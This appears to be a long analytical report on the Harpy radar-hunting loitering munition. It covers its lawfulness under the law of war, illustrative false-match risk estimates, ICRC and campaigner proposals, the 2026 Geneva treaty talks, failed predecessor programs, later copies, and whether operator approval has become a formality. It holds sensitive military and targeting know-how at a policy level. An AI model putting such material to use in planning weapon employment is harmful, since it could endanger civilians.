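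The administration also wants more drones of every kind. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs, and aims for it to start operating in October 2027. The mission statement quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, and does not distinguish between attack and defense.

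By early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive, so the 2023 flowchart was still the latest public version. Some legislators could learn of a new text before the public does, because the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

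## Is it lawful to let a machine choose radars, and would new treaties allow it?

The law of war does not forbid a weapon that chooses which radar to attack. Whether a particular Harpy mission is lawful depends mostly on what else is transmitting in the patrol area, who lives near the radars and how long the drone searches.

The law makes no exception for defense. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing the main rules on attacks, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A Phalanx shooting at an incoming missile and a Harpy diving on a radar must therefore meet the same standards. Israel, India, Turkey and the United States never joined the protocol, but its central rules are also customary law, which binds non-members too.

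### The crew's duties

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives "by nature", along with tanks and warships, because their military role varies little with the circumstances. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it regains its protection once it returns to civilian service. Radars are therefore suitable targets for a weapon whose crew has to decide hours before the strike what counts as a target.

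Distinction also rules out weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC accepts that an autonomous weapon can be lawful if its users can ensure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. One could argue for a stricter view, that the Harpy is indiscriminate because its crew does not know which radar it will hit. The ICRC is mainly concerned about opaque systems, especially those that keep learning after launch, whereas the Harpy compares signals with a fixed list.

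A crew can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. IAI advertises that a Harpy crew doesn't need to know where its target is, but to launch lawfully the crew needs to know a good deal about what else is in the patrol area, including civilian transmitters as well as the enemy's radars.

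The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilians here include a hospital's patients but not the soldiers operating the radar.

An enemy might have two identical radars, one on a bare hill and the other in a courtyard beside a hospital. A commander who knew where they were might approve a strike on the first and reject one on the second. The Harpy would attack either, because its seeker detects only the radar signal. Its fairly small warhead limits the damage nearby but does not make a strike beside a hospital safe. The crew has to plan for any placement it can reasonably foresee, including a mobile radar being driven into town after launch, or draw the patrol area to exclude the town.

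The military advantage can change during the flight too. The ICRC gives an example close to the Harpy's usual mission, in which a force launches autonomous loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defense system. The commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack, which makes some civilian harm easier to justify. But if the commander cancels the accompanying air raid two hours later, destroying the radars may be worth much less, and nobody can recall the drones.

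The third rule, precautions in attack, says attackers must do everything feasible to check that their targets are military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A Harpy crew can do the first two only before launch and cannot do the third at all. This does not automatically make the mission illegal, because "feasible" means practically possible. However, the ICRC says instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

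The ICRC also argues that the law may require militaries to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Under that reading, an air force that owned both Harpys and Harops would need a reason to send the Harpy near civilians. Enemy jamming that would cut the Harop's link could be a good reason, but saving the operator's time probably would not be.

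Governments disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon and no further human input is needed. For the standard Harpy, this is essentially at launch. If the attack began only when the drone dived, no person could make the legal judgments when they were due. The ICRC's position avoids that problem, but it is demanding, since a crew would have to judge at launch whether a strike that might happen nine hours later would be lawful.

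### Radars the crew did not mean to hit

Airports, weather services and merchant ships all use radar, often at frequencies within the range reported for the Harpy NG's seeker. Many of their signals differ from those of missile-guidance radars, so a carefully written library should exclude them. Military and civilian long-range air surveillance radars are harder to tell apart because they do similar work.

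Some radars serve both an air force and civilian air traffic controllers. Such a radar can be a lawful target because of its military use, but it is not clearly a military objective by nature. Its status could change between launch and impact, and destroying it could endanger airliners. A crew that included its signal in the munition's target library would take a much greater legal risk than one that listed only missile-guidance radars.

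A radar-hunting weapon may mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one when both sides own the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defense system. An army may also capture an enemy radar and switch it on. Hitting one's own radar by mistake does not usually break the rules on attacks, which mainly protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. But the risk gives commanders a strong practical reason to limit the weapon's search.

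It is unknown how often the Harpy picks the wrong radar in war. It may never have hit a radar in combat, so an absence of reported mistakes would be weak evidence that it is safe.

Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals much as these loitering munitions do, have hit the wrong radars. In April 1972, US aircraft off Vietnam accidentally hit a US warship, the *Worden*, with two Shrike missiles. In March 2003, a US F-16 pilot in Iraq fired a HARM at a US Patriot battery after its radar locked onto the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

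A person decided to fire in both cases, so human approval does not reliably prevent this kind of mistake. It helps only if the person has information beyond the signal, such as video or an accurate map of friendly units, and enough time to use it. For example, a Harop operator watching video might notice that an antenna is on a school's roof.

An enemy can exploit this by setting up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. A decoy in an empty field only wastes the attacker's drone, but if the decoy is beside an apartment building, the drone may kill civilians without destroying anything of much military value. The law forbids defenders to use civilians as shields, but attackers must still meet their own legal duties when defenders break that rule. The ICRC therefore expects users to consider, before activating an autonomous weapon, how it would react to deception.

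### How the risk grows with the search

Suppose, for illustration, that each neutral transmitter in the patrol area has a 1 percent chance of being mistaken for a target, and that these errors are independent. With *n* transmitters, the chance that at least one is mistaken for a target is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose also that there is one neutral transmitter for every 200 square kilometers. The 4,000-square-kilometer search area from the earlier example would then contain 20 of them, and an area one-tenth that size would contain two. On a long mission, more would start transmitting, perhaps two an hour.

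| Search | Neutral transmitters | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km², brief | 2 | About 2% |
| 4,000 km², brief | 20 | About 18% |
| 4,000 km², 7 hours 20 minutes | About 35 | About 30% |

The risk rises about fifteenfold across the rows even though the drone and its library stay the same, so testing the seeker is not enough to show that a mission is safe. The crew also has to know how many neutral transmitters the drone is likely to encounter, which depends on where it searches and for how long.

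The independence assumption matters because the 20 transmitters may all be the same model of ship's radar, in which case they will probably all match the library or all fail to. If they always match or fail together, the chance of any false match falls from 18 percent to 1 percent, but any error then affects all 20 radars. The average number of false matches is 0.2 in both cases. Shared errors are therefore rarer but more serious, especially if a battery launches dozens of drones with the same library.

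The table also counts only one chance of error per transmitter, but the drone could pass over the same ground 11 times on a full search. If each pass carried an independent 1 percent risk per transmitter, 20 transmitters would produce 220 chances for an error, and the probability of at least one false match would be about 89 percent. That figure is probably much too high, because a signal that does not match on the first pass will usually not match on the next one either.

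A false match does not always lead to a strike on a civilian object. The drone may find a real target with a higher priority, or lose the neutral signal and break off its dive.

### The Red Cross's limits

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The table applies these recommendations to the standard Harpy.

| Recommended limit | Does the Harpy meet it? |
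|---|---|
| Users can understand, predict and explain its effects | Probably, in a small area the crew knows well, but doubtful on a wide search |
| It does not target people | Yes, though a strike may kill the radar's crew |
| It attacks only military objectives by nature | Yes, if the library contains only military radars |
| Its duration, area and scale of use are limited | It can, if the crew plans a tight mission |
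| Civilians and civilian objects are absent | Only in some places, and hard to guarantee for hours |
| People can supervise it, intervene in time and deactivate it | No |

The Harpy best meets the criterion on type of target, because it looks for radars rather than people. The ICRC has ethical concerns about any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but they are strongest for weapons that target people directly. A radar with soldiers inside is an intermediate case between a person and an incoming missile.

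Several of the limits depend on the mission. The ICRC gives no maximum area or duration, so a treaty based on its recommendations would need to set them or leave them to commanders. A 20-minute search of empty desert would probably be acceptable, but a seven-hour search near a port probably would not. The ban on unpredictable weapons might also depend partly on the mission, because the ICRC wants it to cover how people use a weapon as well as its design.

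The Harpy fails the limit on supervision, since nobody can watch the search or stop a dive. The ICRC's 2025 paper is more flexible, and would allow self-destruction or self-neutralization "where necessary". It says that a weapon its users cannot deactivate must have such a mechanism and a backup. The original Harpy destroys itself if it finds no target, so it might meet this version of the limit if it also had a suitable backup. But self-destruction at the end of a search would not help a commander who learned halfway through that refugees had entered the area.

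Older treaties take a similar approach. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. Its definition leaves out some weapons that carry fewer than ten, if each bomb is designed to detect and attack a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Such weapons can be used to attack enemy vehicles, so the countries that negotiated the ban were willing to leave some automated attack legal. But these weapons search a far smaller area than a Harpy, and exempting them from the ban doesn't mean those countries endorsed them.

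### What campaigners want

Human Rights Watch and the advocacy group Article 36 both want a binding treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate all others. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes growing support among governments for a similar "two-tiered approach".

The ban on targeting people would not cover the Harpy. The other ban might, depending on what counts as meaningful control. If people only need to choose the types of radar and limit the search to a small area and a short time, the Harpy could be legal under strict conditions. If someone must be able to stop the attack, the treaty would ban the standard version. Article 36 is concerned with how long and how widely a weapon operates, so it would probably judge a short mission over a small area more favorably than an open-ended one, but it might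 still reject both.

Bode and Watts worry about the precedent existing weapons set. They write that diplomats often treat current practice as "best practices", even though it can also show what a treaty should forbid. The Harpy hunts radars, but 14 of the 24 loitering munitions they studied had profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say an operator must approve each strike with these newer weapons. A rule loose enough to allow the Harpy might also allow the newer weapons to attack without approval.

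### The Geneva draft

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator carrying out those tasks. This definition, which closely fits the Harpy, still applies if a person set the target's parameters or if the weapon only damages objects.

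The draft would not have banned the Harpy outright. It would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also recommended that states limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, and restrict the weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. A carefully planned Harpy mission could satisfy all of these conditions.

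Under the draft, states were to make sure that they could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it had a mechanism such as self-destruction, whereas the ICRC's 2021 recommendations called for someone to be able to stop it. The original Harpy's self-destruction would probably be enough under the draft's wording. The draft's general call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is less clear, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each strike.

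In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and proposed restoring the restriction. This would make little difference to a Harpy programmed to attack only military radars, but it would matter much more for a drone that hunts trucks, because soldiers and civilians may drive the same model.

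In September the United States and Russia forced the removal of further safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The review requirement would have ruled out the standard Harpy if it meant reviewing each target, but a crew could have complied easily if it meant reviewing types of target before launch. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, adds that the two countries removed requirements for the weapons to operate predictably and reliably.

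The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not fully reflect the progress made. Article 36 had expected the consensus process to weaken the draft, and its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) urged states to negotiate new law without delay.

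### Does any proposal separate attack from defense?

None of these proposals allows or bans weapons based on whether they are for attack or defense. The ICRC's limits concern people, predictability, the type of target, the setting and supervision. An automatic gun guarding a base would violate them if it selected people as targets, while an attack weapon with enough safeguards could meet them.

In its 2025 paper, the ICRC lists the development of "offensive" autonomous weapons, such as loitering munitions, among the current trends that could erode existing limits on where and how militaries use autonomy. But it does not propose banning weapons because they are offensive. It seems concerned that weapons sent out to attack tend to travel farther, encounter more kinds of objects and operate with less supervision than those guarding a ship.

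According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks said before the report was adopted that its definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A definition based on purpose could have made it easier to exclude defensive weapons, though the chair did not say that this was why anyone had proposed one.

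The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a class of targets, much as the Pentagon does. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only the class and the weapon selects objects within it. This would include a Harpy on an open-ended search.

Turkey, one of the Harpy's buyers, came closer to a defensive exception at the same meeting. It said that one of the report's provisions on control did not rule out autonomous functions within a mission that a person had already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". But self-protection was only an example, and a Harpy crew also authorizes a mission in advance, so Turkey's reading could cover the drone's attacks on radars too. Turkey added that the report's references to human control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

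### The November 2026 decision

The parties to the convention met again in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. More than 100 countries had been pushing for new law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block the plan.

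Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the promise of a binding protocol in favor of an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, a weaker text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. According to Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, they have until 2028.

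The Harpy therefore faces no new international restriction for now. The September report does not create new obligations by itself, and Turkey made that a condition of its support. A future instrument could limit where and how long such weapons search, or merely restate existing law.

Several countries with a direct interest in the Harpy oppose a binding treaty or prefer something weaker. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the United States favored something more like guidelines because it considered the existing law of war sufficient, and that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. Mills lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty in November. If the existing law is enough, a country can keep its radar-hunting drones and judge each mission under the rules on attacks.

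These governments all have other weapons that a treaty might affect, so they were not necessarily protecting the Harpy in particular. It is also unclear from Israel's opposition whether it regards the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, or would want an exemption for weapons already in service. Turkey was more specific about its industry, saying in September that the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

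The convention is unlikely to ban the Harpy, because it decides by consensus and Israel, India or Turkey could block a ban alone. Countries that want stricter rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but such a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Israel has never joined the landmine ban, and of the four foreign buyers of the Harpy in SIPRI's register, only Turkey has.

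## Why did so few armed forces copy the Harpy, and is that changing?

Scharre asked in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (July 2014) why the Harpy had almost no imitators. Many countries had built automatic systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, but he knew of only one weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked what it found. Engineers had known for decades how to build such weapons, so the technology was not the obstacle.

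Scharre wondered why states had not already built many more weapons like the Harpy, a simple machine with an easily recognized target. His question challenges the common assumption that armed forces will readily use simple autonomous weapons in uncluttered places and hesitate only over machines that approach human reasoning.

### Knowing where to send the weapon

Scharre's main explanation was that a weapon that searches for targets is less useful than it sounds. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile called the TASM, which flew over the horizon to look for Soviet ships. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, reportedly because officers had never properly understood how to use it. A crew that knew where a ship was could fire an ordinary homing missile instead, and a crew that didn't know where the ship was didn't know where to send the TASM.

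Suppose a crew knows where a ship was an hour ago, and the ship can travel at 55 kilometers per hour. It could now be anywhere in a circle of about 9,500 square kilometers. A missile that searches a strip 10 kilometers wide and 100 kilometers long covers 1,000 square kilometers, so it has about a one-in-ten chance of finding the ship if every spot in the circle is equally likely. Most missiles would not find the ship, and some might find a different one.

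Scharre also argued that armed forces have practical reasons to keep an operator involved. An operator reduces the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, or of wasting an expensive munition by missing altogether. He pointed to LOCAAS, a loitering munition the United States developed in the 1990s but never deployed. By 2014 a newer version of LOCAAS had an operator, as did the Harop.

These reasons are more convincing for ships and tanks than for radars. A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, and a drone that can circle for hours doesn't need to know exactly where to look. Scharre accepted that a longer search, or one over a border or choke point, could solve many of the TASM's problems. His explanation therefore leaves open why so few countries had a weapon like the Harpy.

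The richest air forces may have held back partly because they already had anti-radiation missiles to attack radars. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles*, describe radar-hunting drones as a supplement to those missiles. The drones are especially useful to a force that does not control the air, because no pilot has to carry them close to the target. An air force that expects to control the air needs them less.

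The US Navy once had an offensive weapon that searched for its own targets, the TASM. Scharre attributes its retirement to the difficulty of using it rather than to objections to its autonomy.

### The projects that failed

Few armed forces fielded the Harpy, but the idea behind it was common. Zhu and colleagues list radar-hunting drones that companies in the United States, West Germany, France, South Africa and Israel worked on in the 1980s. The seven designs in their main comparison all weighed 120 to 135 kilograms and left their launch boxes on booster rockets. One was the Brave 200, which Boeing began developing in 1979 and packed 15 to a launcher.

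The best-documented failure is Tacit Rainbow, an American missile for B-52 bombers and F-16 fighters. Like the Harpy, it would have searched a set area for radars and attacked them by itself. It could keep patrolling if a radar switched off, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. The Air Force planned to send swarms of these missiles ahead of its aircraft.

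The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) describes a badly managed program. In 1981 the Air Force hired the aircraft maker Northrop to develop the missile by July 1983, at a target cost of $110.9 million. By December 1989 Northrop expected development to cost about $472 million, and the missile still was not ready. The Air Force had begun full development without clearly defining what the missile had to do, and did not issue a proper requirement until 1985. Special secrecy rules exempted the program from the usual high-level reviews until 1986.

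The Navy withdrew from Tacit Rainbow in April 1989. The missile then proved unreliable in tests, according to *Electronic Warfare* (1991), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. The secretary of defense canceled the program in December 1990, when its estimated total cost through 2000 was about $4 billion. The Air Force museum dates the cancellation to 1991 and attributes it to the budget.

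Accounts differ on how much the seeker was to blame. The reference article *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* attributes the cost overruns by 1987 mainly to the seeker's software. But the Inspector General's auditors, who examined the program in 1990, found that the software had passed its qualification and reliability tests. Northrop had probably fixed it by then. If so, the seeker made the missile late and expensive but didn't cause its cancellation. The Air Force had briefly considered a cheaper alternative, Seek Spinner, but dropped it in 1989.

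The Inspector General raised no concern about a missile choosing its own targets, but this is weak evidence by itself because the auditors were examining management rather than ethics. The Air Force's decision to pursue the missile for about a decade, and to hire a second company, Raytheon, in January 1990 to help produce it, is better evidence. It probably would not have done that if it had been uneasy about the weapon's autonomy.

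The German anti-radar drone began as Locust, a joint project with the United States. Zhu and colleagues say the joint project ended for lack of money. The Americans left in 1984 and West Germany continued alone, choosing the aircraft maker Dornier to lead the work in 1989. In 1992 the German government decided to finish developing the drone but not to buy it. The project ended in 1993 or 1994, depending on the account.

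Dornier reportedly never produced a workable seeker. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by the time the government decided against buying the drone, so Germany had much less reason to prepare to attack Soviet air defenses. If the government had objected to the drone's autonomy, it would have had little reason to keep paying for development, although a contract may have bound it to do so.

| Possible cause | Tacit Rainbow | German anti-radar drone |
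|---|---|---|
| Cost | The main documented cause | Unclear, though lack of money ended the earlier joint project |
| Unworkable seeker | Caused delays, but its software passed its tests by 1990 | Reportedly yes |
| End of the Cold War | Plausible, given the date | Reportedly yes |
| Unease about autonomy | No sign of it | No sign of it |

This seems to conflict with Boulanin and Verbruggen's conclusion that discomfort with autonomy helped end American, British and German loitering munitions. But they may have been thinking of later programs, such as LOCAAS, which was meant to find vehicles. If so, both accounts could be right, and armed forces may have worried more about machines that hunt vehicles than about ones that hunt radars.

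American interest in the Harpy also outlasted Tacit Rainbow. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Pentagon thought highly of the drone and in June 1999 chose Raytheon to work with IAI on a version called Cutlass. Cutlass does not seem to have entered service, but the project suggests that the Pentagon did not object to the way the Harpy attacks.

The German project may have contributed to the Harpy. Zhu and colleagues write that IAI used the German drone's airframe, but other accounts trace the Harpy to the plans IAI bought from South Africa. Drones of the period looked so alike that it is hard to tell from their shape which account is right.

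### Why the Harop has an operator

Scharre saw the Harop as part of a trend toward keeping a person involved in choosing targets. IAI first showed the drone in 2009, twenty years after the Harpy's first test, so it could look as if the company or its customers regretted the Harpy's autonomy.

Regret is probably not the reason, because IAI has kept offering drones that attack radars by themselves. It introduced the Harpy NG in 2016 and continues to advertise the Harpy as fully autonomous.

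A wish to attack more kinds of target better explains the change. The Harop's camera lets its operator attack radars that have switched off, and Zhu and colleagues also list missile launchers and other high-value sites as possible targets. IAI needed a way to recognize these targets, and in 2009 people were much better at this than software.

Restraint may still have played a part, since IAI promoted an operator's ability to stop an attack when it launched the Mini Harpy. But the restraint Scharre describes is largely practical, in that commanders do not want to shoot their own side or waste munitions. If that is their main reason for keeping an operator, they may have less need for one as recognition software improves. Commanders who think a person should take responsibility for each attack would keep the operator anyway.

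### Radar hunters since the Harpy

The Harpy is no longer the only weapon of its kind. China had already displayed a very similar drone by October 2018, when Scharre (2018) was still contrasting the Harpy with supervised defensive weapons.

The Chinese drone, the ASN-301, appeared as a mock-up at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in early 2017. Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, called it a near-copy of the Harpy. Army Recognition reports that it can fly for four hours and detect radars up to 25 kilometers away, the same range assumed for the Harpy in the earlier examples.

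It is less certain how freely the ASN-301 chooses its targets. Army Recognition also reports that crews can program it to attack up to eight "pre-determined radar sites". If these are known locations, a person has already picked the targets, and the drone may be closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. If "sites" loosely means types of radar, the drone works much like the Harpy. It might also be able to operate in both ways.

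The Chinese army may already have the ASN-301. Mandal, in *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise*, describes state television footage of troops in eastern China firing a similar drone from a truck. The broadcaster did not identify the drone, but Mandal says it was possibly an updated ASN-301 and could soon enter service. Army Recognition's *China tests ASN-301 anti-radar drone* identifies it as the ASN-301 without qualification and describes such drones as a key part of China's "offensive strike architecture". Mandal's caution seems more appropriate unless China confirms the model.

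Taiwan's version, the Chien Hsiang, is better documented. The government's weapons institute showed a production-ready model in August 2019, with a truck that carries 12 of the drones. The defense publisher Janes compared the Chien Hsiang's airframe with the Harpy's. Bode and Watts add that the drone has no camera and goes back to circling by itself if it loses a radar's signal. An operator would therefore have to make any decision about its target without a picture from the drone.

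The Aviationist's *Taiwan’s Chien Hsiang Loitering Munition ‘Soars’ to Mass Production* (2024) reported that the institute had begun serial production at 48 drones a year and would have nearly 200 by 2025. These figures conflict unless production began much earlier, because building 200 drones at that rate would take about four years. The War Zone's *Taiwan Shows Off Its Radar-Killing Kamikaze Drones* gives a more plausible figure of 104 by 2025.

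The Aviationist also describes a decoy version of the Chien Hsiang, meant to provoke a radar crew into transmitting so that the armed version can find the radar. This would make it harder for the crew to protect itself by staying silent.

Taiwan's choice fits the idea that these drones appeal most to a force that may not control the air. The report of serial production came within days of a report that Taiwan would not develop its own advanced fighter, partly because its military now preferred cheaper weapons suited to fighting a stronger opponent.

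There is less evidence about other countries. Zhu and colleagues name Iranian, Turkish and South Korean radar-hunting drones in a single sentence, without saying whether any are in service or how they select targets.

| Weapon | Developer | Status | Does it choose the radar itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien Hsiang | Taiwan | In serial production by October 2024 | Apparently |
| ASN-301 | China | Displayed in 2017, possibly tested by the army since | Probably, but perhaps only among preset sites |
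| AR-3 | China | On the market, according to Janes' *China developing long-range loitering munition* | Unclear |
| Shahed-238 | Iran | Developed, service unclear | Unclear |
| Kargi | Turkey | Developed, service unclear | Unclear |
| KUS-SX | South Korea | Developed, service unclear | Unclear |

A drone does not belong in this table just because someone has used it against a radar. The Iranian Shahed-136, for example, flies to coordinates that people enter beforehand, so if it attacks a radar, a person chose that target.

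Russia and Ukraine have used many loitering munitions against each other, but Bode and Watts classify none of the six models they identified in that war as a radar hunter. In the United States, Zhu and colleagues describe work on a radar-hunting version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, but do not establish that any service fielded it. Palladyne planned to sell the Harpy to the Pentagon, but no order had been reported.

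Three of the Harpy's four known foreign buyers, China, Turkey and South Korea, have since developed their own radar-hunting drones. This suggests that they found the idea useful, though China also had to replace a supplier that would no longer sell to it. Scharre's count of one is out of date, but still only a handful of countries have these weapons, far fewer than have automatic air defenses.

### Does practice lower the standard of human control?

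Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions are weakening human control even when an operator approves every strike, because the approval may become a formality. Counting radar-hunting munitions could miss this more gradual change.

Their 2023 catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions made in 10 countries and acquired by at least 16. For each weapon, they collected public information on what it can attack, what it does automatically and what its operator does. They then studied how armed forces used such weapons in Libya, in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and in Ukraine.

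All 24 weapons appeared able to navigate at least partly by themselves, and at least eight seemed to have software for recognizing targets or other objects. Bode and Watts worry that when this software suggests a target, the operator may simply trust it, because a soldier launching a small drone near the front line may be frightened, rushed and unable to see much of the area around the target.

Bode and Watts base this concern partly on earlier research into air defenses. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents. Scharre says this happened partly because people did not fully understand how the system worked. If similar habits develop among drone operators, armed forces may accept a quick confirmation as sufficient control without openly deciding that it is. Bode and Watts call this a "perhaps inadvertent" normalization.

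Bode and Watts deliberately chose the weapons in their catalogue from leading producers, newer producers and recent wars, so its proportions may not apply to loitering munitions in general. They left out the Shahed-136 and weapons used by non-state groups. Much of their information comes from manufacturers, who may exaggerate what their products can do. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they cannot tell whether armed forces use the listed autonomous functions.

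They also make a small error in sorting the weapons. Their summary gives eight designed mainly against armor and 13 against people, but the accompanying lists contain nine and 12. This does not affect their argument, because in either case only three of the 24, the Harpy, Harop and Chien Hsiang, are mainly for attacking radars.

One could reply to Bode and Watts that the standard of human control has risen since 1989, because most of the weapons in their own catalogue require an operator's approval and the Harpy, one of the oldest, does not. Bode and Watts accept that direct human control over targeting is a widely accepted principle, and they want a treaty to protect it, but they question how much control an operator's approval provides.

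Whether control has declined also depends on the comparison. A Switchblade operator has more control over a strike than a Harpy crew, and may have more than a mortar crew, which often cannot see its target and can never call back a shell. But a soldier who finds and identifies a target probably understands the situation better than one who confirms a suggestion on a screen.

The reply shows that manufacturers have not generally abandoned human approval, but it does not show that the approval is careful. To judge that directly, we would need to know how often operators reject a machine's mistakes. If a drone's software suggests 100 targets and 10 are wrong, an operator is a valuable safeguard if they reject nine of the 10, but adds little except delay if they approve all 100. Armed forces do not seem to publish such figures, so the claim that control has weakened is plausible but unproven.

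### Has autonomous attack spread to vehicles and people?

The ability to find targets other than radars has spread. The Australian Drone40, for example, can reportedly identify a T-72 tank from its radar profile, the pattern of radio waves it reflects, even if the tank transmits nothing. Its manufacturer says the weapon will never attack without a person's authorization.

It is much harder to establish whether anyone has used this ability without an operator's approval. The best-known possible case is still the Kargu-2 in Libya. The United Nations panel made its claim in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not say outright that the drones had killed anyone or had been in autonomous mode during the attacks.

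Before the panel's report, the manufacturer, STM, advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, it said that autonomy was only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed the description rather than the drone. If they are right, manufacturers' brochures don't reliably show what a weapon can do.

Statements from Ukraine seem to conflict on whether it has fully automated any attacks. In October 2022 Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, said that Ukraine already carried out fully robotic operations "without human intervention". But in a report published in January 2023, he said that Ukraine had not yet crossed the line into attacks without a human decision. His earlier remark may have been about operations other than strikes. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called attacks without a human decision "a logical and inevitable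 next step" that same January.

More recent evidence is also inconclusive. Taiwan is developing a larger loitering munition, the Chien Feng IV, with the American company Kratos. Taipei Times (2025) relayed a report in December that the munition could have autonomous targeting and work in swarms, but neither feature is confirmed. IAI's 2025 brochure for the Mini Harpy doesn't make clear whether the weapon can automatically attack targets other than radars.

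Militaries have probably attacked vehicles with autonomous weapons. The ICRC has said that they have used such weapons against enemy tanks, though it does not identify particular strikes. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a deliberate autonomous attack on people.

The lack of a confirmed attack on people is not strong evidence that none has happened. A drone's wreckage may look the same whether or not an operator approved the strike. Investigators would need the drone's records or reliable testimony from its crew, and an army has little reason to provide either.

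Jamming is already a reason to prefer the Harpy to the Harop, and it could also encourage autonomous attacks on targets other than radars. Scharre wrote in 2014 that a drone that loses contact with its operator must either stick to targets a person has already chosen or hunt for new ones. Zhu and colleagues expect future radar-hunting drones to use artificial intelligence to rank targets and change plans during an attack. If the same methods work against vehicles, a crew could set a drone to require approval while its link holds and attack by itself when the link fails.
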